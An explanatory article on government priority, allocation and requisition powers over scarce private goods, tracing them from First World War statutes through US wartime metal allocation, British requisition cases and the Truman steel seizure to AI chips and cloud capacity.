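# Government priority and requisition powers over private goods in emergencies, from wartime steel to AI chips and cloud capacity

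## What priority and requisition powers are

Priority and requisition powers let a government intervene between a private supplier and its customers when something is scarce. With a priority power, officials can make a steelworks fill the navy's order for plate before a bridge builder's. With a requisition power, they can take the plate and pay for it. Britain and the United States worked out the modern forms during the First World War. The main American law today is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. Its use now extends well beyond war. The Conference Board, an American business research group, lists uses after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, during the Covid-19 pandemic and in the infant formula shortage of 2022.

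### The four powers

A priority order (American officials also say "rated order") is one that a supplier must by law accept and fill before its other orders. Without the duty to accept, a supplier could avoid the duty to fill the order first by refusing it. The opening section of the Defense Production Act, now in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the President require that a contract for the national defense "take priority over performance under any other contract or order" and require anyone capable of the work to accept it. The government is still a customer and pays for what it orders. A displaced customer is a buyer whose delivery is delayed by a priority order.

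Allocation is a government decision that divides a scarce material, service or facility among its users. The same section of the Act grants this power, and the state can use it without buying anything. For example, an official might give hospitals two thirds of a month's oxygen and welders the rest. An official's job is much harder under allocation than under priority, because the official has to know who the users are and what each would do without the goods. This is probably one reason allocation is rare compared with priority. The Conference Board notes that the Defense Department writes priority into nearly all its eligible contracts.

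Requisition powers let the state compel a holder of goods to give them up, or to give up their use, in return for payment. The state can requisition goods from whoever holds them, including a buyer who has only just received them, and it can take them temporarily and then return them. It can also requisition unfinished goods. The White House's *Executive Order No. 2664* (1917), for example, covered ships still being built.

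Compelled production intrudes more on a supplier's business than a priority order does, because the state tells the firm what to make. Under the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, the President may, in war or when war is imminent, order products from any firm that usually makes them or could make them. If the owner refuses the order, or refuses a price that a department head has judged reasonable, the government may occupy and run the plant, and the owner faces up to three years in prison. Compelled production can be hard to distinguish from a priority order, because the Defense Production Act also reaches any firm capable of the work. A workable test is whether the firm has to change what it makes or only the sequence of its work.

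Several milder tools resemble these four. In an ordinary purchase, the state waits its turn and pays the seller's price. A subsidy pays for new supply, and firms can refuse it. A price ceiling limits what buyers pay and an export ban keeps goods in the country, but neither determines which buyers in the country get the goods.

News coverage often conflates these powers, partly because Congress put so many of them into one law. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, lists priorities, requisition, rationing of consumer goods, and wage and price ceilings among the original Act's provisions. Congress let four of the Act's seven titles lapse in 1953, including those on requisition and price control. The main survivors are Title I, on priorities and allocations, and Title III, on purchases, loans and subsidies to expand supply.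 Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a subsidy for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. When President Trump "invoked" the Act over munitions in June 2026, he used a section on voluntary agreements between the government and private firms, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Neither action required suppliers to put government orders first.

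### A hundred valves and three buyers

Suppose a factory makes 100 valves a month and sells them at $10 each. A carmaker orders 40 of this month's valves, and a little later a hospital group orders the other 60. Then an epidemic begins, and the state needs 40 valves immediately. The table shows one plausible outcome for each power.

| What the state does | State gets | Hospitals get | Carmaker gets | Who goes short |
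|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys on ordinary terms | 0 | 60 | 40 | The state, until next month |
| Places a priority order for 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The hospitals, whose order came last |
| Allocates the month's output | 40 | 50 | 10 | Mostly the carmaker |
| Requisitions the carmaker's delivered valves | 40 | 60 | 0 | The carmaker, against payment |
| Compels the factory to convert a second line | 40, some months later | 60 | 40 | Customers for whatever the second line made before |

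The priority order has the worst result. The factory sells 100 valves either way and is barely affected, but the hospitals lose 40 during an epidemic, because the order fixes only who comes first and the factory's contracts determine who gets the rest. An official who wants to avoid this has to allocate the valves, and then justify giving the hospitals 50 rather than 55. Under requisition, the factory is unaffected and the carmaker gets $400, which covers the valves but not the losses on the cars left unfinished. Compelled production takes no valves from either buyer, but the new valves arrive late.

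A separate question, which British suppliers raised early, is whether the hospitals can sue the factory for their missing valves. According to Hansard (1915), the record of debates in Parliament, Sir Charles Henry asked that September whether firms could obtain relief if government orders stopped them from filling civilian contracts. The minister, Christopher Addison, replied that an Act of that year already provided for such cases. A clause in a later wartime bill, also in Hansard, would have made compliance with a government requirement "a good defence" to a claim for breach of contract, and the House of Lords then reworded it. Such a defence leaves the loss with the hospitals, whereas without it the factory has to compensate them even though it was following government orders.

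The law report of *Metropolitan Water Board v Dick Kerr Co* (1918) reproduces a letter in which the Minister of Munitions required a contractor to stop work for London's water board "forthwith" and await instructions about the contractor's plant and labour. The board went to court in May 1916.

### Why governments do not simply pay more

A national treasury can outbid almost anyone, so compulsion needs a justification. Much of the justification is that buying takes time. The carmaker and the hospitals already hold contracts, so the state can buy those valves only if someone agrees to sell or to break a contract. Officials would have to find each holder and bargain, and a holder who knows the state is desperate will wait for a better offer. Some holders would not sell at any price, such as a hospital with patients on ventilators or a foreign government with its own treasury.

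The other reason for these powers is cost. This month's supply is 100 valves whatever anyone offers. If the three buyers bid the price up from $10 to $50, the factory takes in $5,000 instead of $1,000, and the state pays $2,000 instead of $400 for its 40 valves. Legislators in the First World War cared about cost as well as speed. In *An Act Making appropriations for the naval service* (1917), the U.S. Congress created a $115 million fund for "more economical and expeditious delivery" of materials and munitions. British regulations printed in The Edinburgh Gazette (1916) went further. Judges who set the price of factory output that the state had claimed did not have to consider the market price. They were to look at the cost of production and the factory's usual profit before the war.

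The standard objection is that the $50 price gives the carmaker a reason to redesign the part and a tap maker a reason to start making valves. It also sorts buyers by urgency without any official having to guess. A compulsory order at $10 does none of this, and a pre-war profit gives nobody a reason to build a second factory. The objection is strongest where new supply can arrive within the emergency. Where a plant takes years to build, a high price mostly moves money to whoever already holds the goods. Price also sorts buyers by their means, so a rich carmaker may outbid a poor hospital that needs the valves more. The two sides are also arguing partly about different things, because a state can jump the queue and still pay the market price, which keeps much of the incentive for new producers. The British rule of 1916 combined power over the queue with power over the price, but a priority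 order doesn't have to include both.

Some critics worry more about the law's scope. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the free-market Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilisation into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. This criticism applies mainly to Title III, which covers funding, and much less to the power to have an order filled first.

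### The statutes of 1914 to 1917

Britain's first Defence of the Realm Act, in August 1914, let the government issue regulations on the powers and duties of the Admiralty and Army Council. That November, *The British Defense of the Realm Consolidation Act* (1914) allowed the two bodies to claim all or part of the output of any works making arms or warlike stores, or to take over the works. About 260 regulations supplied the detail, according to 1914-1918-online's *Defence of the Realm Act (DORA)* (2017), and Canada, Australia and New Zealand passed similar laws. By February 1916 the government could claim the output of factories making food, clothing or "stores of any description". It also ranked factory work by priority. According to Commercial Motor's *The meaning of certified war work*, new locomotives, mining machinery and most civilian vehicles fell into the bottom class, Class C, unless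 the maker had authority to rank them higher. The February regulations also made it an offence to lie to secure priority.

The American laws separated the powers more clearly. The U.S. Congress (1916), in section 120 of the National Defense Act, made the government's wartime orders obligatory, put them ahead of all earlier contracts, and authorised the President to seize the plant of a manufacturer who refused. The naval law of March 1917 added powers to change or cancel existing contracts, to claim a factory's output, and to take over a factory whether or not it had a government contract. That August the U.S. Congress (1917) extended requisition to food, fuel and the plants that produced them, and made hoarding a crime. It exempted what a household reasonably needed for itself and the seed a farmer needed for his own land.

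A requisition can work as an allocation, as one order shows. On 28 December 1917 the Secretary of War requisitioned all the electricity that the Niagara Falls Power Company could generate from its canal. Under an agreement made at the same time, the government waived delivery as long as the company sold the power to listed firms in amounts the government set. A paper mill that drew water from the canal was not on the list. It had no water from February to the end of November 1918 and lost $304,685 in overheads. In 1931 the Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Holmes, held that the government had to make good the loss because the mill owned its water right and was not merely a buyer with a contract.

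These laws remained in effect after the war. Congress's industrial mobilisation section derives from section 120, and the 1917 power to order ships and war material is still in the U.S. Code under the title *Procurement of ships and material during war*. Both are standby powers, which a government could use at short notice, whether or not it ever does.

### AI chips and cloud capacity

The drafters of 1917 were thinking of shells, ships and coal, but today's scarce goods include the hardware used for artificial intelligence. An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. A model consists largely of billions of numbers, and using it means repeatedly multiplying huge tables of them. An AI chip does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, far more than a laptop's main processor. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known AI chips, and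 TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Other firms supply the memory and build the finished servers, so a chip passes through several companies and countries before a customer can use it.

Cloud capacity is computing power that customers rent from a provider. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the largest providers. A customer may rent one machine for an hour or reserve thousands of AI chips for a year, but the hardware stays in the provider's data centres. Unused computing time can't be stored, so there is no stockpile for a state to take. The machines a government would want may also be running other customers' programs and processing their data.

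### What to ask of any such power

Section 120 applied only when the country was at war or close to it, but the Defense Production Act lets the President act whenever he deems a contract necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Congress has widened the term "national defense" to include energy production and emergency preparedness.

The supplier may have to deliver sooner, deliver to somebody else, hand goods over, rebuild a production line, or pass the government's priority on to its own suppliers, a requirement known as flow-down. The loss may fall on the displaced customer, the supplier, the owner of the goods or the taxpayer, and the statute often leaves the courts to decide which.

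Last, the power needs a check, such as a judge who can reopen the price or an end date set by the legislature. Congress set 1 March 1918 as the end date for the half of the 1917 naval powers that covered peacetime emergencies. It gave the Defense Production Act an end date too, but by Neenan and Nicastro's count it had renewed the Act 53 times by 2023. When the Act expired in October 1990, Congress took ten months to renew it and backdated the renewal to the day the Act had lapsed.

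## Steel and copper in the American war economy, 1940 to 1945

In 1942 American manufacturers had hundreds of thousands of orders with some claim to priority and too little metal to fill them all. War production rose from 2 percent of total output in 1939 to 10 percent in 1941 and 40 percent in 1943, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. Officials first tried to direct scarce metal with priority ratings, then switched to allocation for steel, copper and aluminium in 1943. Most histories credit that switch with a large part of the American production record, but some economic historians think it came too late to matter much.

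### The law and the people who used it

The priority power came from an Act of June 1940, which Congress amended twice. The last version, in the Second War Powers Act of March 1942 (U.S. Congress, 1942), let the President put four kinds of order ahead of any other delivery: military orders, orders for allied governments, other orders he judged necessary for national defence, and subcontracts for any of these. He could also make firms accept them. If defence needs would cause a shortage of a material, he could allocate it on whatever conditions he thought necessary. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed risked a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

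Under the Act, a firm that broke a contract by complying with an order also owed no damages, even if a court later held the order invalid. British suppliers had raised the question of such liability in 1915.

The Office of Production Management ran the ratings from January 1941, under William Knudsen of General Motors and the union leader Sidney Hillman. In January 1942 President Roosevelt replaced it with the War Production Board, which had a single chairman, Donald Nelson, formerly a purchasing executive at the retailer Sears. Nelson had formal authority over priorities, allocation and military buying, but he left the buying to the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission, which built merchant ships. According to Alan Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, he did so because many of the Board's staff came from industry and would have been buying weapons from their former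 employers, and because training them would have taken too long.

Nelson also let a joint Army and Navy board assign the ratings on military and merchant shipping orders. This was probably hard to avoid, because his agency had nobody to review that many contracts. But it meant that the officers who wanted the goods also decided how urgent the orders were.

### How the top rating lost its value

The ratings began as three letters, A, B and C, each with ten numbered steps. A mill had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. (The American system today has only two grades.) *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) explains that almost every order drifted to the top because an official who rated an order A-1 was safe from blame if the goods came late and had no reason to rate it lower.

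Contractors then made the problem worse by passing their ratings on to suppliers. According to *Defensive War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history, a contractor with an A-rated order could put the same rating on any material he judged he needed. This was an early form of flow-down, with no limit on quantity. One A-1 contract for tanks could produce A-1 orders for plate, wire, bearings and paint.

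In November 1941, the month before the United States entered the war, orders rated A-1 to A-10 took 97.5 percent of the copper that officials were distributing. The Office of Production Management's *Report on Allocations and Priorities of War Materials* (1942) projected that, at that rate, only 44,000 of the 1,752,000 short tons (2,000 pounds each) expected the following year would remain for all other buyers. Americans had used about a million tons in 1940. The projection overstates the civilian loss, since machine tools and some health needs also had A ratings. Still, the office concluded that ratings alone could no longer control the flow of scarce materials.

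Officials tried adding grades to the priority ratings. In November 1941 they split A-1 into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later put AA and AAA above them. Congress appropriated almost $100 billion within six months of Pearl Harbor. In the first half of 1942 the military and other agencies signed contracts worth more than $100 billion, more than the economy had produced in any earlier year. By June manufacturers were sending Washington as many as 130,000 applications for ratings a week.

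The Board set quarterly limits on how much metal each programme could have, but the officials who issued ratings exceeded those limits. A rating also had no expiry date. People in industry began to call it a "hunting license" because it entitled the holder to look for metal.

### One hundred tons of copper

Suppose a mill has 100 tons of copper for the quarter and receives three orders, all with the top rating. A shipyard first asks for 60 tons for cable, then a shell plant asks for 50 tons for cases, and finally a radio maker asks for 30 tons for wire. Since the ratings are equal, the mill fills the orders by date received. The shipyard gets 60 tons, the shell plant gets 40 and the radio maker gets nothing.

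The Army needs the radios for a landing, so an official creates a higher grade for them. Now the radio maker gets 30 tons, the shipyard still gets 60, and the shell plant drops to 10. The officers responsible for the shells and the ships then ask for the new grade and get it. The mill again has 140 tons of top-rated orders and can rank them only by date.

The ratings are all genuine, but together they cover 40 tons that do not exist. Nobody has decided that radios matter less than cable, and the shipyard may not even need its cable this year.

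*Full Tide of War*, a later part of the official history, describes how the Navy could receive electrical equipment for ships that were a year from launching while an urgent Army order waited. Inspectors found steel in some shipyards that the yards could not use for 18 months, while the Navy badly needed escort vessels. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because materials had not arrived.

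A firm that expects this will order early, order more than it needs and hold on to what it gets. Each response is reasonable for the firm but worsens the shortage for other firms.

The Board had already restricted civilian production to free metal. About 400 orders prohibited the use of scarce materials in certain goods, such as chrome in baby carriages, and about 350 limited or stopped the manufacture of particular products. The last civilian car of the war came off the line on 10 February 1942. Gropman adds that many small firms went bankrupt because they could not get materials.

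### The Controlled Materials Plan

The Board first replaced the ratings with the Production Requirements Plan, which it made compulsory for metal-using plants in mid-1942. Each plant reported its orders, stocks and needs, and officials in Washington worked out how much of each material it could buy. The reports uncovered large surplus stocks, but makers of bolts or bearings seldom knew which weapons their parts would go into, and the Board had too few staff to process the forms. Time magazine called the plan "unlamented" when its successor arrived.

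Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had run the joint Army and Navy board, moved to the War Production Board in September 1942 to design that successor. He combined several rival schemes with help from British advisers, who were flown over because Britain already allocated its steel. The Board announced the result, the Controlled Materials Plan, on 2 November. The plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July.

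The plan covered three metals. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) lists carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium, and officials steered the rest of war industry by controlling those. Each quarter went roughly as follows:

1. Contractors reported how much metal each product needed, including the needs of their subcontractors. Agencies such as the War Department, the Navy and the Maritime Commission added up the reports and submitted claims. There were seven of these "claimant agencies" at first and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).
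2. The Board estimated what the mills would produce, and its Requirements Committee cut the claims to fit.
3. Each agency received an allotment of each metal and had to adjust its programme to match. It then divided the allotment among its main contractors.
4. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest to subcontractors. An allotment number travelled with every order down to the mill, where it worked as a ration ticket.

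Makers of standard parts, who sold small amounts to many customers, got their allotments directly from the Board. The essential change, as Gropman stresses, was that ratings no longer affected mills' deliveries of the three metals. Once the committee had approved a programme, it had as strong a claim on metal as any other programme, up to the amount of its allotment.

The Navy now claims 60 of the same 100 tons for cable, and the Army claims 80 for shells and radios. The committee allots 40 tons to the Navy and 60 to the Army. The Navy puts off cable for ships that will launch next year. The Army gives the radio maker its full 30 tons and cuts the shell programme to 30. The radio maker keeps 10 tons and passes an allotment for 20 to the firm that draws its wire.

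| Tons of copper | Ordered | Same top rating | Higher grade for radios | Higher grade for all | Allotment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship cable | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Shell cases | 50 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Radio wire | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 140 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The supply is 100 tons of copper in every version, and allocation still gives two of the three programmes less than they asked for. But allocation limits the total promised to the supply, so the shell plant learns of its cut before the quarter begins and can hire and order for 30 tons. Under ratings, it holds a valid claim to 50 tons and discovers the shortfall when the metal fails to arrive. Ratings only set the order in which claims are filled, which works when the highest-rated claimants want less than the whole supply.

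The real allotments fitted the supply less neatly. Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce the Board's figures for the last quarter of 1943:

| | Expected supply | Agencies' claims | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |

Claims for copper exceeded supply by 31 percent, partly because agencies expected a cut and padded their requests. The Board then deliberately allotted about 5 percent more copper than it expected to have, because some allotments always went unused as they were passed down. In the end, the agencies passed on slightly less than the supply.

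The plan also left out components. Suppliers still filled orders for valves, motors, pumps and bearings by priority rating, and those with more AA-1 orders than they could fill still took them in date order. A shipbuilder could therefore have all its steel but no valves. The Board was already scheduling some scarce components, such as compressors and jewel bearings, and in February 1943 it extended this control to a longer list. It approved orders for the scarcest, moved work between plants and froze delivery schedules. Later that year it required contractors on some programmes to trace each part to a finished weapon, but it dropped the requirement in February 1944 because the paperwork was unworkable.

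### Did the controls raise output?

Munitions output, measured at 1943 costs, rose from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943. In an influential 1951 history, Eliot Janeway used similar annual totals to argue that the Controlled Materials Plan "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". Many later historians agreed, including Rockoff in his earlier work.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff found from the Board's monthly index that munitions output was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Copper production had peaked in June. Aluminium followed in October and steel the next March, and the mills then cut back because orders were falling. They also tested for dates when growth in each type of munitions changed pace. Most types sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or early 1944. Only ammunition accelerated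 in between, in February 1943, before the plan had taken even partial effect.

They think it unlikely that firms changed their behaviour as soon as the Board announced the plan. The Board had little credibility left by then, and a firm that expected rationing had a reason to hoard. They also doubt that agencies obeyed at first. The office that distributed aluminium shapes to aircraft makers overstated its needs and, for about two quarters, did not force the production cuts that its allotment implied.

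In their view, output rose quickly because the government offered very good terms, and it rose when it did because factories take time to build. After-tax corporate profits grew about 40 percent between 1939 and 1942. Alcoa, the main aluminium producer, tripled its production between 1941 and 1943 after government contracts removed most of the risk of building new plants. Such contracts are closer to what Title III of the Defense Production Act later provided for than to anything in Title I.

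The monthly figures refute Janeway's version. They also undercut any claim that the failure of the priority ratings crippled production, since munitions output nearly quadrupled between 1941 and 1942. They are weaker evidence on whether the plan improved the mix of what factories made. In the copper example, all four methods use the same 100 tons, so an index of total output would hardly show whether the Army got its radios. Output per ton of steel was already climbing before the plan and rose a little faster for a while afterwards. The data also cannot show what a working allocation system would have done in the summer of 1942, when shortages were at their worst, because none existed then.

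Part of the credit may belong to cuts in the war programmes that officials made months before the first allotments under the new plan. In October 1942 the Board's planning committee reported that the programmes for 1943 came to $115 billion, which it judged impossible. The Army had set its own supply programme for 1942 at $62 billion that February, and by mid-November it had cut this to $31 billion, about what industry delivered. The plan let officials make such cuts every quarter, which was useful but less than Janeway claimed for it.

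The Controlled Materials Plan was also slow to set up. The priority ratings had clearly failed by the spring of 1942, but allocation of the three metals was not fully in force until more than a year later. Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked for the reason in Eberstadt's papers and found files almost entirely about staffing. Few people who understood materials control were willing to move to Washington full time.

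## Requisitioned ships and seized steel mills: who may take, and who is paid

During the Second World War the War Production Board directed the use of America's copper without owning it. A government that takes possession of a ship, a hotel or a factory goes further, and the owner can usually sue, arguing either that officials had no power to take the property or that they paid too little for it. British and American courts have upheld both arguments, even in wartime cases. They have been much less willing to compensate customers who were waiting for the goods.

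### De Keyser's Royal Hotel

In May 1916 the British army took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel, on the Thames Embankment in London, for administrative work. The receiver running the hotel gave the guests notice and handed over the building, but told the army in writing that it had no right to take the hotel. The company later claimed £13,520 for the first nine months and a fair rent after that. The government replied that it had no legal duty to pay anything, but offered, as a favour, whatever a Losses Commission thought reasonable for "direct and substantial loss".

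The army had relied on the wartime Defence of the Realm regulations, but in court the government's lawyers relied on the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown holds without any Act of Parliament. They argued that the King had a duty to protect the country and could therefore take anyone's property in time of danger. The trial judge dismissed the hotel's claim because the Court of Appeal had accepted much the same argument in an earlier wartime case.

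In the House of Lords' *The Attorney-General and De Keyser's Royal Hotel, Limited* (1920), Lord Dunedin used history to answer the government's claim that temporary wartime use of land belonged to the prerogative. Before 1708 the Crown bargained for land and paid for it. From 1708 Parliament passed Acts for particular sites, each with a way of fixing the payment, and from 1798 it passed general ones. The records contained no case of the Crown taking land and claiming a right not to pay. The Act of 1798, passed during the war with revolutionary France, covered exactly the temporary wartime use at issue. Under it, a general could mark out the ground he needed and negotiate with the owner. If the owner refused, the general could take the land at a value set by a jury. The Defence Act of 1842 kept this scheme and was still in force in 1916.

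Dunedin concluded from this that if an Act covers everything the Crown could do under the prerogative, and attaches conditions, then "it is the statute that rules". Otherwise the Crown could ignore any condition it disliked.

As a fallback, the government argued that the duty to pay was one of the "restrictions" on acquiring land under the older Acts, which the Defence of the Realm Act of 1914 allowed regulations to suspend. Dunedin thought the word fitted rules about giving notice but not an obligation to pay. He added that the 1914 Act authorised only what public safety required, which might include the army's use of the hotel but did not include using it for free. The company won a fair rent.

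Dunedin did not ask whether the army needed a hotel, because he thought the authorities had to judge that. The ruling therefore gave owners a way to enforce the terms of a taking but very little help in resisting one. It also depended on a statute, because the prerogative survived where Parliament had not legislated.

### Merchant ships for the Falklands

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. Britain's navy had too few transports, tankers and repair ships for a campaign 8,000 miles away. The catalogue entry for a Ministry of Defence ministerial file, *Falklands* (1982), shows that officials had a draft order ready by about 3 April and planned to requisition the liner Canberra and the ferry Norsea. The Queen approved the Order in Council, an order made on ministers' advice, on the evening of Sunday 4 April.

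The order rested on the prerogative. The trade minister, Iain Sproat, told Parliament that the Crown could requisition any merchant ship within British jurisdiction "in times of war or acute national emergency" (Hansard, 1982). The new order covered only British ships, wherever in the world they were. The De Keyser ruling was apparently no obstacle, since the Act of 1842 was about land. Payment, however, was based on a statute. The Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, told the House in a written answer that owners would receive compensation under an Act of 1939, with a tribunal for disputes.

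The Privy Council's draft *Requisitioning of Ships Order 1969*, written for Hong Kong, provided for a standby power that would let ministers requisition any British ship, wherever it was, if an invasion of the colony became imminent, which never happened.

By 8 April 1982 the government had requisitioned five ships: Canberra, the cargo ferry Elk and three tugs. At the end of that month, Hansard's *merchant ships requisitioning* named 16 requisitioned ships and 18 chartered ones, which the government had hired by agreement. By 16 June, two days after the Argentine surrender, ministers reported 24 requisitioned and 28 chartered. Official totals differ slightly, with 50 names on a list given to Parliament that December and "some 45" in the defence white paper published the same month.

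Most of the chartered ships were tankers, including eight whose names begin with "British", while the requisitioned ships were mainly liners, ferries, tugs and trawlers. Tanker owners hire out ships for a living and could treat the navy as another client, but liner companies had passengers with tickets. Compulsion can therefore suit a willing supplier, since a requisition probably gave a liner company a better answer to passengers' complaints than a voluntary charter would have.

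Owners did fairly well. By 31 October 1982 the government had paid them about £120 million for hire and running costs, according to Hansard, and another £29 million for stores they had supplied and for consequential losses. It kept the figures for individual ships confidential.

The order had limits, and the government had to rely on money and goodwill for what it did not cover. It did not apply to British-owned ships registered in other countries. One repair ship, Stena Inspector, moved from the Swedish to the British register before the navy took it up. Nor did the order cover sailors. The UK Government (1982) reported in its white paper on the campaign that volunteer civilian crews manned all the merchant ships, helped by small naval parties. The task force commander wrote in his despatch, printed in the London Gazette, that the operation "could not have been mounted" without the cooperation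 of owners, masters and crews.

The white paper credited contingency plans drawn up before the war. The government then paid for more readiness. It decided that the replacement for Atlantic Conveyor, a cargo ship lost in the campaign, would have a prefabricated helicopter deck. It also took an option to use the new ship for exercises each year.

### Truman and the steel mills

Thirty years earlier, President Truman had tried to do something similar with steel mills and lost. In late 1951, with American troops fighting in Korea, the United Steelworkers union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. Wage and price controls were in force under the Defense Production Act, so the government had a stake in the terms. The union announced a strike for 31 December. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which ran the wage controls, and the union postponed the strike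 while the Board worked. The Board's recommendations did not produce a settlement, and the union set a new strike date of 9 April 1952.

A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's mills. FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (2024) reproduces the order. Sawyer was to set the terms of employment, and he told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States. The companies could still pay dividends and interest, and in practice the seizure changed little except who decided wages.

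Truman had three statutes available and used none of them:

- Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 let the government seize a plant that refused or failed to fill orders placed under the Act. The government admitted that the steel dispute did not meet the Act's conditions.
- Title II of the Defense Production Act let it requisition equipment and condemn land and buildings. The government's lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".
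- The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a labour law, let it ask a court to delay a strike by up to 80 days. The union had already waited 99 days at the government's request.

The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled against the government on 30 April, an appeal court suspended the ruling the same day, and the Supreme Court heard the case on 12 May. On 2 June it held by six votes to three that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the President's power had to come from an Act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted it had no Act to rely on, and Black reasoned that command of the armed forces did not include taking private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. Congress could have authorised the seizure, but in 1947 it had voted down a power to seize plants in emergency strikes.

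Chief Justice Vinson, dissenting, thought this made the President a "messenger-boy". Truman had reported to Congress the morning after the seizure and promised to accept whatever it decided, but Congress had not acted. In Vinson's view, a president could keep the defence programme going for a few weeks until Congress could legislate. He also read the statutes in Truman's favour, arguing that if Congress allowed seizures when a single plant failed to fill an order, it could hardly have meant to forbid them when the whole programme was at risk.

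Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, agreed with the result and wrote the opinion that lawyers now cite most. He sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done:

1. Where Congress has authorised the action, the President's power is at its greatest. A court would presume that a seizure under an Act was valid, and the challenger would have to prove otherwise.
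2. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight". The outcome depends on events more than on legal theory.
3. Where the action conflicts with what Congress has said or implied, the power is "at its lowest ebb". A court can uphold the President only by finding that Congress had no right to legislate on the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had passed three laws on seizure and Truman had followed none of them. Dunedin had reasoned similarly about the hotel. British and American law differ when no statute applies. The Crown could still requisition ships by prerogative in 1982, while an American president has, on Jackson's account, only the uncertain authority of the "zone of twilight".

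The government's best precedent was President Roosevelt's seizure of a North American Aviation aircraft plant in June 1941, which was awkward for Jackson because he had been Attorney General at the time. He distinguished that case and wrote that a judge could not treat an advocate's press statements as authority "even if the advocate was himself". He also worried that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies", citing Weimar Germany, where governments had suspended basic rights more than 250 times in 13 years under a clause meant for emergencies. He thought Britain's wartime system safer because Parliament could dismiss the ministers who held the powers.

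The government also argued that the steel companies did not need their mills back at once, since they could sue for money later. Black replied that earlier decisions cast doubt on whether an owner could recover anything for an unlawful taking. De Keyser's company had faced a similar problem, because under the law of the time the Crown could not commit a civil wrong, and the company had to accept that the taking was lawful in order to claim rent. In both countries, an owner who thought a taking unlawful was better off asking for the property back than for money.

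The steelworkers walked out after the ruling and stayed out for about seven weeks.

### The requisition title and its lapse

The U.S. Congress' *Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) originally had seven titles: priorities and allocations, requisition, expansion of supply, price and wage controls, labour disputes, credit controls, and general provisions. Truman's lawyers found Title II, the requisition title, cumbersome.

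The President could requisition equipment, supplies or materials only after finding that the national defence needed them too urgently to allow time for another source, and only after exhausting every other way of getting them on fair terms. He set the compensation himself, at the property's value on the day of the taking. An owner who disagreed received 75 percent of that sum promptly and had three years to sue for more. If the President offered $100,000 for a machine that the owner thought was worth $140,000, the owner received $75,000 while pursuing the claim. This kept small firms from having to accept a low offer because they needed the cash.

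The Act also let owners buy back property the government no longer needed, usually at its current fair value. The government did not have to offer this for interchangeable goods, such as copper bars, or for items worth less than $1,000.

Congress let four of the Act's titles expire in 1953, including Title II, which covered requisition. The other three covered price and wage controls, labour disputes and credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Congress formally repealed Title II in the 2009 reauthorisation, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Title I survived, but the President can no longer use the Act to requisition a machine that somebody already owns.

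### The seizure powers that survive

Other statutes still allow the government to take over a plant, and the three main ones let it do so when the firm does not comply with an order.

| Law | When the government can use it | What it can order | If the firm does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 18, Selective Service Act | Whenever the President finds that prompt delivery serves national security | Goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission | Seizure of the plant; for wilful refusal, up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
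| Industrial mobilisation section, Title 10 | In war or when war is imminent | Anything the firm usually makes or could make | Seizure of the plant; up to three years in prison |
| Naval procurement law of 1917 | In war | Ships and war material | Seizure of the factory |

Section 18 is the only one of the three that applies in peacetime. According to the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* (2019), the President must first consult the National Security Resources Board, a planning body that the government abolished in 1953. The more important limit is the word "exclusively", which appears to refer to the purpose of the purchase and not the type of product. The President could therefore order boots for the army, but not boots that Congress had funded for civilian relief.

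A clause specific to steel lets the President, through the Secretary of Defense, require steelmakers to reserve a share of their output for military orders. The same section lets him take immediate possession of a mill that refuses. The government has to pay for what it takes under any of these powers. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3816*, a plain-language summary, lists fair payment for the goods and for a seized plant under Section 18. The Title 10 section of the U.S. Code entitles the owner of a seized plant to "a fair and just rental".

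Presidents have kept these laws ready for use. President George H. W. Bush's *National Security Industrial Responsiveness* (1991) delegated the ordering powers under all three laws on 8 January 1991, nine days before the Gulf War air campaign began.

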